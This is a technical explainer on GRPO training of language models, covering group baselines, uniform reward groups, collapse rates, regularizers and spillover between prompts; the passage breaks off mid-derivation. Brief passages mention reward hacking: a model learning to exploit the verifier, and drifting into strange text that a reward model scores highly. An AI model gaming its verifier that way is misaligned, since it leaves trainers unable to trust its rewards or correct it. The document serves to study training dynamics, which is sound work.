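# What models learn when every sampled answer to a prompt is bad or every one is good

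## How training on groups of sampled answers works

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. The model generates answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use this stage to make models better at mathematics and programming, and to shape how they write, what they refuse and whether they respond "I don't know" when they lack an answer.

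Much of this training now works by comparing answers. The software samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, reinforces those that beat the group's average and discourages those that fall below it. The best-known method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by Zhihong Shao, Peiyi Wang and colleagues on training a model for mathematics. The comparison depends on the answers differing in quality, because if they all fail or all succeed, none of them beats the average. If the scores differ only slightly, GRPO can give that small difference as much weight as a large one.

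### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities.

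Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the software samples a group of G answers from the current model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 and 16 as the conventional group sizes; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

Each sampled answer is then scored. If a program can check the answer, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code, that program is the verifier, and it gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Programs can't check an essay or a piece of advice this way, so developers use a reward model, which is a model trained to give each answer a graded score for quality. Reward models can also be used in subjects where programs can check answers. *DeepSeekMath* used one for mathematics, and one of its arguments for comparing answers within a group was that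 reward models themselves usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

The software next converts the rewards into advantages. An answer's advantage is a signed weight that is positive if the answer did better than its group and negative if it did worse. Its magnitude is larger the further the answer's reward is from the rest of the group's.

Last comes the change to the model. For every token in an answer, the software works out which small adjustment of the parameters would make that token more likely in that place, and multiplies the adjustment by the advantage. In a simplified form of the notation that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses for the whole family of methods:

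change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log(probability of the answer)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters increases the quantity after it fastest. An answer with a positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, one with a negative advantage moves them in the opposite direction, and one with zero advantage contributes nothing. The software adds up these contributions over all the answers in the batch, updates the model and repeats the process with new answers.

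In GRPO, as Lambert notes, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose a correct solution opens with a pleasantry and takes a wrong turn halfway before recovering. The pleasantry and the wrong turn get the same advantage as the line that solved the problem. Over many groups, the effects on irrelevant tokens should roughly cancel, provided such tokens appear about as often in bad answers as in good ones. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a separate reward for each reasoning step, which did better than a single reward at the end. The single reward is still the usual arrangement, and the rest of this account assumes it.

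### Why training subtracts a baseline

The simplest rule of this type skips the comparison and uses the raw reward as the weight. This is the core of REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its updates point in the right direction on average, but each one is very noisy because it is based on a handful of random samples.

If three answers have rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the raw rule makes all of them more likely, including the worst, because every reward is positive. The best answer gains on the others only because its reward pushes it up slightly more, and the effect of that small difference appears only after a lot of averaging. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward first gives −0.05, 0 and +0.05, so the rule makes the worst answer less likely and the best more likely.

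The number subtracted from each reward is the baseline. It reduces noise without changing the average direction of training. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so they cannot all rise together. An equal push on every answer therefore cancels to exactly zero when each answer is weighted by how often the model produces it. Subtracting the same number from every reward removes only a push of this kind. This holds as long as the baseline does not depend on the particular answer it applies to.

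*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline that takes little computation, the running average of all rewards so far in training. Because prompts differ in difficulty, this average is too low for an easy question and too high for a hard one. For some years the standard alternative was a learned value model, a second network that takes an unfinished answer and predicts its final reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually uses a value model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later applied it to language models.

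With language models, the value model takes up a lot of memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once under PPO: the model being trained, a frozen reference copy, the value model and the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* also describes this burden, noting that the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained. It adds that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that predicts accurately at every earlier token.

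GRPO drops the value model and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. The rewards for the group's answers already indicate how well the model does on the prompt, so no network has to predict this. In *DeepSeekMath*, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. These gains show that training works without a value model, but not how much the group baseline contributed to them.

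Ahmadian and colleagues tested more directly whether language models need PPO's extra components. On dialogue and summarization tasks, a plain policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. They attribute this to pretrained models having less noisy updates than the randomly initialized networks PPO was designed for, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each position.

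Computing the baseline from samples for the same input predates GRPO. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied it to a model that predicts solutions to the travelling salesman problem. Their version, which became known as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the *other* answers. GRPO's group mean also includes the answer's own reward, which strictly speaking breaks the condition that the baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to.

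The breach turns out to be harmless. The group's total reward is the answer's own reward plus G − 1 times the average of the others, and rearranging that gives:

reward − average of the others = G/(G − 1) × (reward − group mean)

If one of eight answers is correct, leave-one-out compares its reward of 1 with the other answers' average of 0, which gives an advantage of 1. Mean-centering subtracts the group mean of 0.125 instead, which gives 0.875. Multiplying the mean-centered advantage by 8/7 gives the leave-one-out advantage for every answer in any group of eight. This factor changes only the overall size of the training steps, which the trainer sets through the learning rate anyway, so Bay and Yearick treat the two methods as one.

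The choice of baseline determines whether a group whose rewards are all equal changes the model. With a running average of 0.6 as the baseline, eight correct answers (reward 1) would each have an advantage of +0.4 and eight wrong ones (reward 0) would each have −0.6, so both groups would still change the model. Every advantage is zero if the baseline is instead the group's own mean reward or, for each answer, the mean reward of the others in the group.

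### The GRPO formula

GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, rᵢ is its reward, m is the mean of the G rewards, s is their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean), and ε is a small constant. The division puts all groups on one scale. Whatever the rewards' units, the advantages in a group average zero and have a typical size of about one. A variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division.

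The formula in *DeepSeekMath* has no ε, so when all the rewards in a group are equal, it divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding ε to the denominator. The numerator is still zero, so the result is zero. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools, includes ε for numerical stability, and the sample code in Lambert sets it to 0.0001.

Training can use up to three other devices alongside the advantage. Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion (20%, say) from its value when the model wrote the answer. The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the objective. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. An entropy bonus adds a small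 reward for spreading probability over more possible tokens, which Schulman and colleagues recommend "to ensure sufficient exploration".

Not all of these are active in a given run. Clipping reduces the incentive to keep changing the probabilities but, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, sets no hard limit on how far they move. It has no effect when the software makes only one update per batch of answers, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the model has not yet changed when the update is computed. The KL penalty has become less common for reasoning tasks. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a public training library, gives its default strength as zero and cites several studies that found it inessential. Ahmadian and colleagues, working with a learned reward model, call the penalty crucial because the model's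 text loses coherence without it. The two positions are compatible because a model can drift into strange text that a reward model scores highly, whereas a verifier that checks a final number offers less to exploit. Neither the KL penalty nor the entropy bonus depends on how the answers in a group compare with each other.

### Eight answers, right or wrong

With a verifier the whole calculation depends on two numbers, the group size G and the number k of correct answers. The mean is k/G and, as Bay and Yearick show, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Ignoring the tiny constant, each correct answer receives √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). For eight answers:

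| Correct answers (k) | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

In the row for k = 1, the correct answer is 0.875 above the mean, and dividing by 0.331 gives an advantage of 2.65. Each of the seven wrong answers is 0.125 below the mean, which gives −0.38. These seven add up to −2.65, up to rounding, because the advantages within any group sum to zero. In the row for k = 7 the signs are reversed, so the one failure gets −2.65 and each of the seven successes gets 0.38. When the group is evenly split, every answer's advantage is the same size.

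The rarer outcome in a group thus gets more weight per answer. This seems sensible on a hard prompt with a single success, since that success is the most informative answer in the group. But the formula gives it the same weight whether it reached the right number by sound reasoning or by a guess.

In the first and last rows, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the answers. When all eight fail, one may have a slip in its final line and another may be completely confused, but the verifier gives both a 0. Likewise, when all eight succeed, a clear, economical proof and a rambling one that reaches the result by luck both score 1, so training favors neither.

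Running code may give slightly different figures from the table, which divides by G when computing the standard deviation. Some software, including the example in Lambert, divides by G − 1 instead. For groups of eight, this shrinks every advantage by about 6%, so +2.65 becomes +2.47, but the pattern stays the same.

The value 2.65 is also the largest size an advantage can have. Bay and Yearick consider only right-or-wrong rewards, but Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that for rewards of any kind, no advantage in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1) in size. After normalization, the advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to at most G. If one answer has advantage a, the others must add up to −a, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is −a/(G − 1). The squares of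 all G advantages therefore add up to at least a² + a²/(G − 1). This total can't exceed G, so a² ≤ G − 1.

The limit is 2.65 (√7) for G = 8, 3.87 for G = 16, and 7.94 for the 64 samples used in *DeepSeekMath*. If the small constant is negligible, a group reaches the limit whenever one answer differs from all the others and the others tie exactly, regardless of the size of the difference.

The bound only partly protects training from an absurdly large reward. Li and colleagues show that as one reward in a group of G answers grows towards infinity, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) and the advantages of all the others approach −1/√(G − 1), however good those answers are. If a faulty reward model gives one answer a score of 100 while the other seven range from 0.2 to 0.9, the seven all receive advantages of about −0.38. The best and worst of them differ by only about 0.02, so training hardly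 distinguishes between them.

### Two graded groups

Graded rewards bring out a further property of the division. Consider two groups of three answers, one with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both have a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.408 in the first group and 0.0408 in the second. Dividing each distance from the mean by the spread gives:

- first group: −0.5/0.408, 0/0.408, +0.5/0.408, which is −1.22, 0, +1.22
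- second group: −0.05/0.0408, 0/0.0408, +0.05/0.0408, which is −1.22, 0, +1.22

The gaps in the first group are ten times as wide, but the advantages are identical because the division keeps only the relative sizes of the gaps. The small constant does little to prevent this. With ε at 0.0001, the best answer in the second group still gets +1.22, and the constant would halve the advantages only if the scores were within about 0.0001 of each other.

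Scores like these arise easily in practice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for writing and advice tasks. A language model judges each item on a prompt-specific checklist as met, partly met or unmet, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. It also gives the answer an overall mark out of ten. If the prompt sets checkable limits, such as a word count, a program tests those. Suppose a prompt has no such limits and the checklist and overall mark count equally. Three answers that each satisfy half the checklist and earn overall marks of 4, 5 and 6 then receive 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. An answer that fails everything, a middling one and a perfect one receive 0, 0.5 and 1. Standard GRPO would give the two groups equal weight. Weng and colleagues turned off the division in their training, so the first group would have carried a tenth of the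 weight of the second.

These examples leave two questions. The first is what happens to prompts whose groups yield only zeros. Hugging Face's library logs the share of these prompts at every step, and a method named DAPO discards their groups, but neither fact establishes how common such prompts are or whether the model still changes on them. The second is what a model learns from near-ties, where a difference of a few hundredths of a point produces a full-sized update.

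## How common uniform groups are and what still changes on them

Whether a group comes out uniform depends on its size G and on the success rate p, the probability that one sampled answer to the prompt earns the reward. The software draws the answers independently, so all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Under right-or-wrong rewards these are the only two ways to get a uniform group, so:

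chance of a uniform group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of eight answers is uniform with probability 0.05^8 + 0.95^8. The first term is negligible and the second is 0.66, so the model learns nothing from about two groups in three. The probability is the same for a prompt the model solves 95% of the time, but nearly all the uniform groups are then ones where every answer passes.

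| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 20% or 80% | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10% or 90% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

The formula should be applied to each prompt's success rate, because using the dataset's average can give a badly wrong estimate. If a model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50% and every group is uniform, but the formula gives a 0.8% chance of a uniform group at p = 0.5. This chance is a convex function of p (its graph curves upward), so an estimate from the average success rate is never too high and is usually too low.

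### How large a group a hard prompt needs

At p = 5%, a trainer needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of a mixed group (at least one success and one failure). Bay and Yearick ask for slightly more than this. They show that GRPO's update for a prompt is the group's standard deviation times a contrast between the correct and wrong answers. In a very large group, this standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)). In small groups it is lower on average, partly because it is zero whenever the group is uniform. With eight answers at p = 5%, it averages only 54% of its large-group value.

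To keep the shortfall below a fraction ε, their group-size law requires roughly:

G ≥ 1 / (8 × ε × p(1 − p))

By exact calculation, a group needs 11 answers at p = 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5% to reach 95% of the large-group factor. The formula gives 53 for the last case because it is an approximation that gets worse near the extremes. It describes how close a single group comes to the large-group factor, not how best to divide a fixed number of answers among prompts. At p = 5%, one group of 69 reaches 95% of the factor, while eight groups of eight, each on a different prompt, use about as many answers and reach 54% each.

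### Rates in datasets and training runs

Bay and Yearick also applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With eight answers per prompt, 44% of groups would be uniform. The share falls to 32% at 16 answers, 23% at 32 and 17% at 64. When they drew groups directly from the recorded attempts instead of using the formula, they got 43% at eight answers and 30% at 16.

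Llama failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on all 64 for another 7.2%. Bay and Yearick treat this combined 11.2% as uniform at any group size, which is probably too strong. A model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem fails all 64 attempts more than half the time, so a larger group would sometimes include a success.

The wording of a prompt can make uniform groups far more common. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the word problems of GSM8K. Under a prompt with instructions but no worked examples, 62.6% of the model's outputs had the required answer tags, but only 0.08% had the right answer. Some outputs repeated the question, and others contained fragments of web code. At that success rate, a group of eight has a 0.994 probability of containing no right answers, so a run of 200 steps would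 generate 6,400 groups, of which only about 40 would be mixed. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, for which the formula gives 80% mixed groups.

Hou calculated these shares from average success rates, so the real share of mixed groups should be lower than 80%. In the training log for two runs with the three-example prompt, between 44% and 72% of the answers belonged to mixed groups in the batches Hou reports from the start and end of training. Each batch held only 32 groups, so these figures are noisy.

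Hou also trained the model on the bare question, where its accuracy began at 0.23%. At first, each step produced an average of about 0.6 correct answers out of 256. Two runs that differed only in random seed reached 8.9% and 1.3% accuracy after 80 steps. When almost every group is uniform, the outcome of a run can depend on which few prompts happen to produce a correct answer.

Training also changes the rate because it changes p. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, reports that the share of all-passed prompts kept rising during training. These prompts take up places in the batch but add nothing, so there are fewer prompts to average out the noise. Bay and Yearick reproduce the shape of the curve by assuming that prompts drift toward mastery. Their fit explains 92% of the variation, but a generic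 leveling-off curve explains 98%, so the data are consistent with their account but don't establish it. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), on models that operate phone apps, describes the same drift. After training, low-spread groups were the most common kind and were most concentrated where the mean reward was close to 1.

### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measure how common uniform groups are with the Advantage Collapse Rate, the fraction of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically one millionth. The definition counts groups, although the paper's introduction refers to the share of *batches* that collapse. GRPO already computes the standard deviation, so the metric takes almost no extra computation.

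He and colleagues trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, sampling eight answers per prompt. The share of uniform groups averaged 45% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model it was 40%, with 24.8% all-failed and 15.2% all-passed. These figures are close to the Big-Math estimate, even though He and colleagues chose the problems to avoid uniform groups.

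The rate early in training also predicts how a run ends. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, He and colleagues compared the average rate over the first 100 steps with final accuracy on a test set, and found a correlation of −0.785. Their fitted line is:

final accuracy (%) = 51.4 − 29.6 × early collapse rate

A run that starts with 50% uniform groups instead of 20% ends with accuracy about nine points lower on average. The starting rate is therefore a useful early warning, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop the uniform groups cause. A larger model tends to have both fewer uniform groups and higher accuracy, and it would be more accurate even if uniform groups were harmless. Tests of sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, also showed that a low rate was necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient.

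A single overall rate can also hide a category in which training has almost stopped. Suppose a batch contains 900 mathematics prompts, 20% of which give uniform groups, and 100 requests for harmful instructions, 95% of which give groups where every answer complies. The overall rate is 27.5%, which looks ordinary, but the model is learning almost nothing from the harmful requests. Trainers should log the rates of all-failed and all-passed groups separately for each category of prompt. A rise in all-passed groups usually means that the model has mastered the prompts or learned to exploit the verifier, whereas a persistent share of all-failed groups means that it is stuck. The average advantage can't replace these counts, because advantages sum to zero in mixed groups as well as uniform ones.

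With graded rewards, exact ties are rare, and a threshold of one millionth misses groups that almost tie. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents* instead counts answers whose advantage is within 0.1 of zero. This catches more near-ties, but it also counts answers with near-average rewards from groups whose rewards vary substantially. Logging the distribution of the groups' reward standard deviations avoids both problems.

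### Whether the zero is an error

An all-failed group produces a zero update even though the model still has something to learn, but these zeros are part of a correct average. Mean-centered advantages equal leave-one-out advantages up to a constant factor, so over many groups the average update points exactly in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. When the success rate is 0.1%, about 99.2% of groups of eight produce no update, and the remaining 0.8% produce updates about 125 times the average size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this average, but the zero updates stay zero.

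The exact gradient, which a trainer would get from unlimited samples, is itself small at the extremes. Let C be the average of ∇ log(probability of the answer) over correct answers and W the same average over wrong ones. Only correct answers earn a reward, so the gradient of the success rate is p × C. An equal push on every answer cancels out, which means that p × C + (1 − p) × W = 0. Solving this for C gives C = (1 − p)(C − W), and therefore:

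gradient of the success rate = p(1 − p) × (C − W)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 50%, 0.0475 at 5% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. A small factor does little harm near p = 1, where the model has almost nothing to gain, but the factor is just as small near p = 0, where the model has almost everything to gain.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a version of this for rewards of any kind. If s is the standard deviation of the reward over all the answers the model might give to a prompt, the size of the exact gradient for that prompt is at most:

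6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw outputs. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient vanishes whenever the rewards are nearly equal, whether they are all high or all low. Adam, the usual optimizer, does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient remains negligible beside the others.

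Small gradients and unlucky sampling tend to occur together, so Razin and colleagues removed the effect of sampling by using classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They prepared the networks so that the correct label had almost no probability on some inputs. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels reached it quickly. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/s², where s is the spread of the rewards, compared with log(1/s) for supervised training. Making the spread ten times smaller multiplies the first bound by 100 but adds only a fixed amount to the second.

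Their language experiments covered seven text-generation datasets, three of which contained many prompts whose sampled answers had low rewards with almost no spread. On one of these, the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates and sampling temperatures did no better, but supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.537.

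That evidence comes from GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by today's standards. Later work applies the idea to groups. Bay and Yearick give the exact size of the update for a finite group, and He and colleagues measure how often that update is zero in larger models. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula for mixed groups to safety training. None of the three repeats the exact-gradient experiment on a modern language model, which has far too many possible answers to compute the gradient exactly.

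The theory distinguishes two kinds of prompt that can look the same in a log because both produce all-failed groups. A prompt with a success rate of p = 10% produces an all-failed group of eight 43% of the time, but its exact gradient is substantial, and larger groups or repeated visits will recover the signal. On a prompt with p = 0.01%, more samples mostly give a more accurate estimate of a gradient that is close to zero.

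### The pull of the KL penalty

If the recipe includes a KL penalty, that penalty still pulls the model toward the reference model on every answer in a uniform group.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this effect in reinforcement learning with a verifier (RLVR). The experiment used 190 problems from the MATH benchmark that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either solved in all of 512 attempts or failed in all of them. Under GRPO, the advantages on these problems vanished, and the KL penalty dominated what remained of the update. This follows almost directly from the formula, so the experiment is mainly a check that no other factor was involved.

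The KL penalty can be dominant and still be weak. Its default weight in that paper is 0.001, and it has no gradient while the model is identical to the reference. It would therefore have no effect on a model trained only on uniform groups from the start. In an ordinary run, mixed groups on other prompts move the model away from the reference, and the penalty on the uniform groups pulls it back.

The penalty pulls the model toward the reference model whether or not the model has improved. On a prompt that the model has learned to solve during training, this means a pull back toward the reference model's less reliable answers. That should correct itself, because once failures reappear, the groups become mixed and the rewards improve the model again. When every answer to a prompt fails, there is no such correction, and the penalty still pulls the model toward the reference model's answers, even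 if those also failed.

### How an entropy bonus flattens the answers

With an entropy bonus as well, the model has a different destination. Chen and colleagues derive it for the case where every answer within reach gets the same reward, in their case a set of unsafe answers to a harmful request. Write β for the KL weight, γ for the entropy weight (a different quantity from the γ in the bound above), π(y) for the model's probability of answer y and ref(y) for the reference model's. With the advantages at zero, training maximizes:

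−β × Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y)) − γ × Σ π(y) log π(y)

The first sum is the KL divergence, and the second, with its minus sign, is the entropy. Collecting the terms in log π(y) gives:

β × Σ π(y) log ref(y) − (β + γ) × Σ π(y) log π(y)

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so β log ref(y) − (β + γ) log π(y) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives:

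π(y) ∝ ref(y)^α, where α = β/(β + γ)

Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the KL and entropy weights are equal. Then α is ½, and the new probabilities are proportional to √0.9 and √0.1, a ratio of 3 to 1, so the 90/10 split becomes 75/25. If the entropy weight is nine times the KL weight, α is 0.1 and the split becomes about 55/45. The model returns to the reference if there is no entropy bonus (α = 1), and all answers become equally likely if there is no KL penalty (α = 0).

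Flattening doesn't specifically favor bad answers, and in theory it can help. If the reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and only the rarest is good, equal weights raise the good one to about 2.4%. A group of eight would then contain it 18% of the time instead of 0.8%. But a language model has an enormous number of possible answers, most of them useless, and much of the probability taken from the most likely answer goes to those. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues found that entropy weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 lowered the training reward from 0.101 to 0.080, 0.024 and 0.011, respectively. Chen and colleagues observed that unsafe answers became more varied during safety training but remained common, as their theorem predicts when no safe answer is within reach. The theorem describes the end point of this process, and a real run may stop well before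 reaching it.

### Spillover from other prompts

The same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so an update from one prompt also changes the answers to others. To first order, meaning for small steps, the size of this effect follows from the update rule. Write η for the learning rate and xᵢ for the prompt that produced answer yᵢ. The log-probability of any answer y to another prompt x′ then changes by the inner product of the whole batch's step with its own gradient:

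change in log π(y | x′) ≈ η × Σ Aᵢ × ⟨∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), ∇ log π(y | x′)⟩

The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is positive if the adjustments that favor the two answers point in similar directions, negative if they conflict and zero if they are unrelated. The formula contains no reward for y, and x′ need not be in the batch. Suppose a correct answer to one prompt has an advantage of 2.65 and opens by restating the question. If its inner product with a similar opening on another prompt is 4 and the learning rate is 0.01, the log-probability of that opening rises by 0.106, making it about 11% more likely, even if all eight answers to the other prompt failed.

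The formula is a special case of Ren and Sutherland's general account of finetuning. Computing it for whole answers takes a lot of compute, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, applies it only to the first token of the answer. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), on models that handle images and text, cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during finetuning. If so, measurements taken before training remain informative for a while. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, took such measurements in honesty training and found strong spillover between prompts with opposite correct answers.

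When a recipe drops both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a uniform group contributes a gradient of exactly zero, and answers to its prompt change only through spillover from updates on other prompts. *DAPO* has no entropy bonus and omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. He et al. also set the KL weight to zero.

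Some of those updates come from gradients at earlier steps. Adam updates the parameters using a running average of past gradients, so they keep changing for a while even if every group in the current batch is uniform. AdamW, the variant used in *DAPO*, can also shrink all the parameters slightly at each step, regardless of reward.

Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps the answers to a uniform prompt close to their original form. If spillover makes some answers to a mastered prompt wrong, those answers fail and the rewards start to correct them. But if it changes only tone, length or layout, which the verifier doesn't check, every answer still passes and the rewards don't correct the change.

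### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a model gives a bad answer to a certain prompt one time in a thousand. A group of eight answers contains at least one bad answer with probability 1 − 0.999^8, or 0.8%. The other 99.2% of groups are all-passed, and the prompt looks mastered in the log. If the run visits the prompt ten times, the failure has a 7.7% chance of appearing. It takes 2,995 answers, or 375 groups of eight, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Once the model is in use, a million answers to prompts of this kind would contain about a thousand failures.

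Training is more likely to correct a rare failure if the same failure can occur on many prompts. *DAPO* samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts per step, so a failure that occurs in 0.1% of answers would appear about eight times per step. A lone failure in a group of 16 gets the largest possible negative advantage, −3.87, but only if the verifier recognizes it. If the verifier gives the bad answer a 1 like the others, the group stays uniform even though it contains a failure.

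While the failure is absent from the sampled answers, only regularizers and spillover change how often it occurs, and they can as easily make it more common as less common. Trainers who worry about a particular failure therefore have to test for it separately. If they check 3,000 answers to the relevant kind of prompt and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

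## Whether to divide by the spread of the rewards

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change uniform groups, but it affects the weight of every other group. With right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick's proven formula for the size of the update gives this effect exactly.

### The size of the update

Suppose k of the G answers in a group are correct. The mean reward is m = k/G, and the standard deviation s satisfies s² = m(1 − m). As before, C and W are the averages of ∇ log(probability of the answer) over correct and wrong answers, but here only over those in the group. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − m)/s and each wrong one −m/s. Correct answers make up a share m of the group and wrong ones a share 1 − m, so the update, averaged over the group, is:

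m × (1 − m)/s × C − (1 − m) × m/s × W = m(1 − m)/s × (C − W) = s × (C − W)

Without the division, the s in the denominator disappears and the update is s² × (C − W). Both versions push the model in the same direction, away from the wrong answers and toward the correct ones. They differ in the coefficient, shown here for groups of eight:

| Correct answers | Coefficient with division (s) | Relative to an even split | Coefficient without division (s²) | Relative to an even split |
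|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 66% | 0.109 | 44% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 87% | 0.188 | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 97% | 0.234 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.25 | 100% |

Dividing by the spread of the rewards triples the coefficient of a group with one success and doubles that of an evenly split group. Compared with mean-centering alone, this raises the weight of near-uniform groups relative to evenly split ones by a factor of about 1.5, but near-uniform groups still count for less.

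When one answer in eight succeeds, dividing by the spread gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38. Only the success gets a larger advantage than answers in an even split, where every advantage has size 1, and the average size across the group is 0.66. Descriptions of GRPO often overstate the effect on very easy and very hard prompts. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says these prompts get systematically larger advantages than prompts with a 50% success rate.

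The percentages in the table are calculated as if the contrast C − W were equally long in every group. With a single success, C comes from one answer instead of an average over four, so it is noisier and usually longer. In the extreme case where the gradients for all eight answers have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, the extra length exactly offsets the smaller coefficient. A near-uniform group then moves the parameters as far as an even split does, but the extra length is sampling noise.

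Dividing by the spread raises a hard prompt's coefficient less when many of its groups are uniform. Without the division, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets on average 19% of the coefficient of a prompt with a 50% success rate, whatever the group size. With the division, it gets 44% in very large groups but only 25% in groups of eight, because two thirds of the hard prompt's groups of eight are uniform and still have a coefficient of zero.

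### A different objective

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the spread does not change the average direction of training. It also gives a counterexample for graded rewards. But in a batch of many prompts, changing the length of each prompt's update changes the direction of their sum, so the model trains for a different objective.

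The gradient of the success rate, as derived earlier, is p(1 − p) × (C − W), with C and W averaged over all the answers the model might give. Mean-centering follows this gradient, so it raises the average success rate across prompts. GRPO's update in very large groups is √(p(1 − p)) × (C − W), which is the same gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)). To find the objective, we need a function of p whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and 2 arcsin(√p) has that slope:

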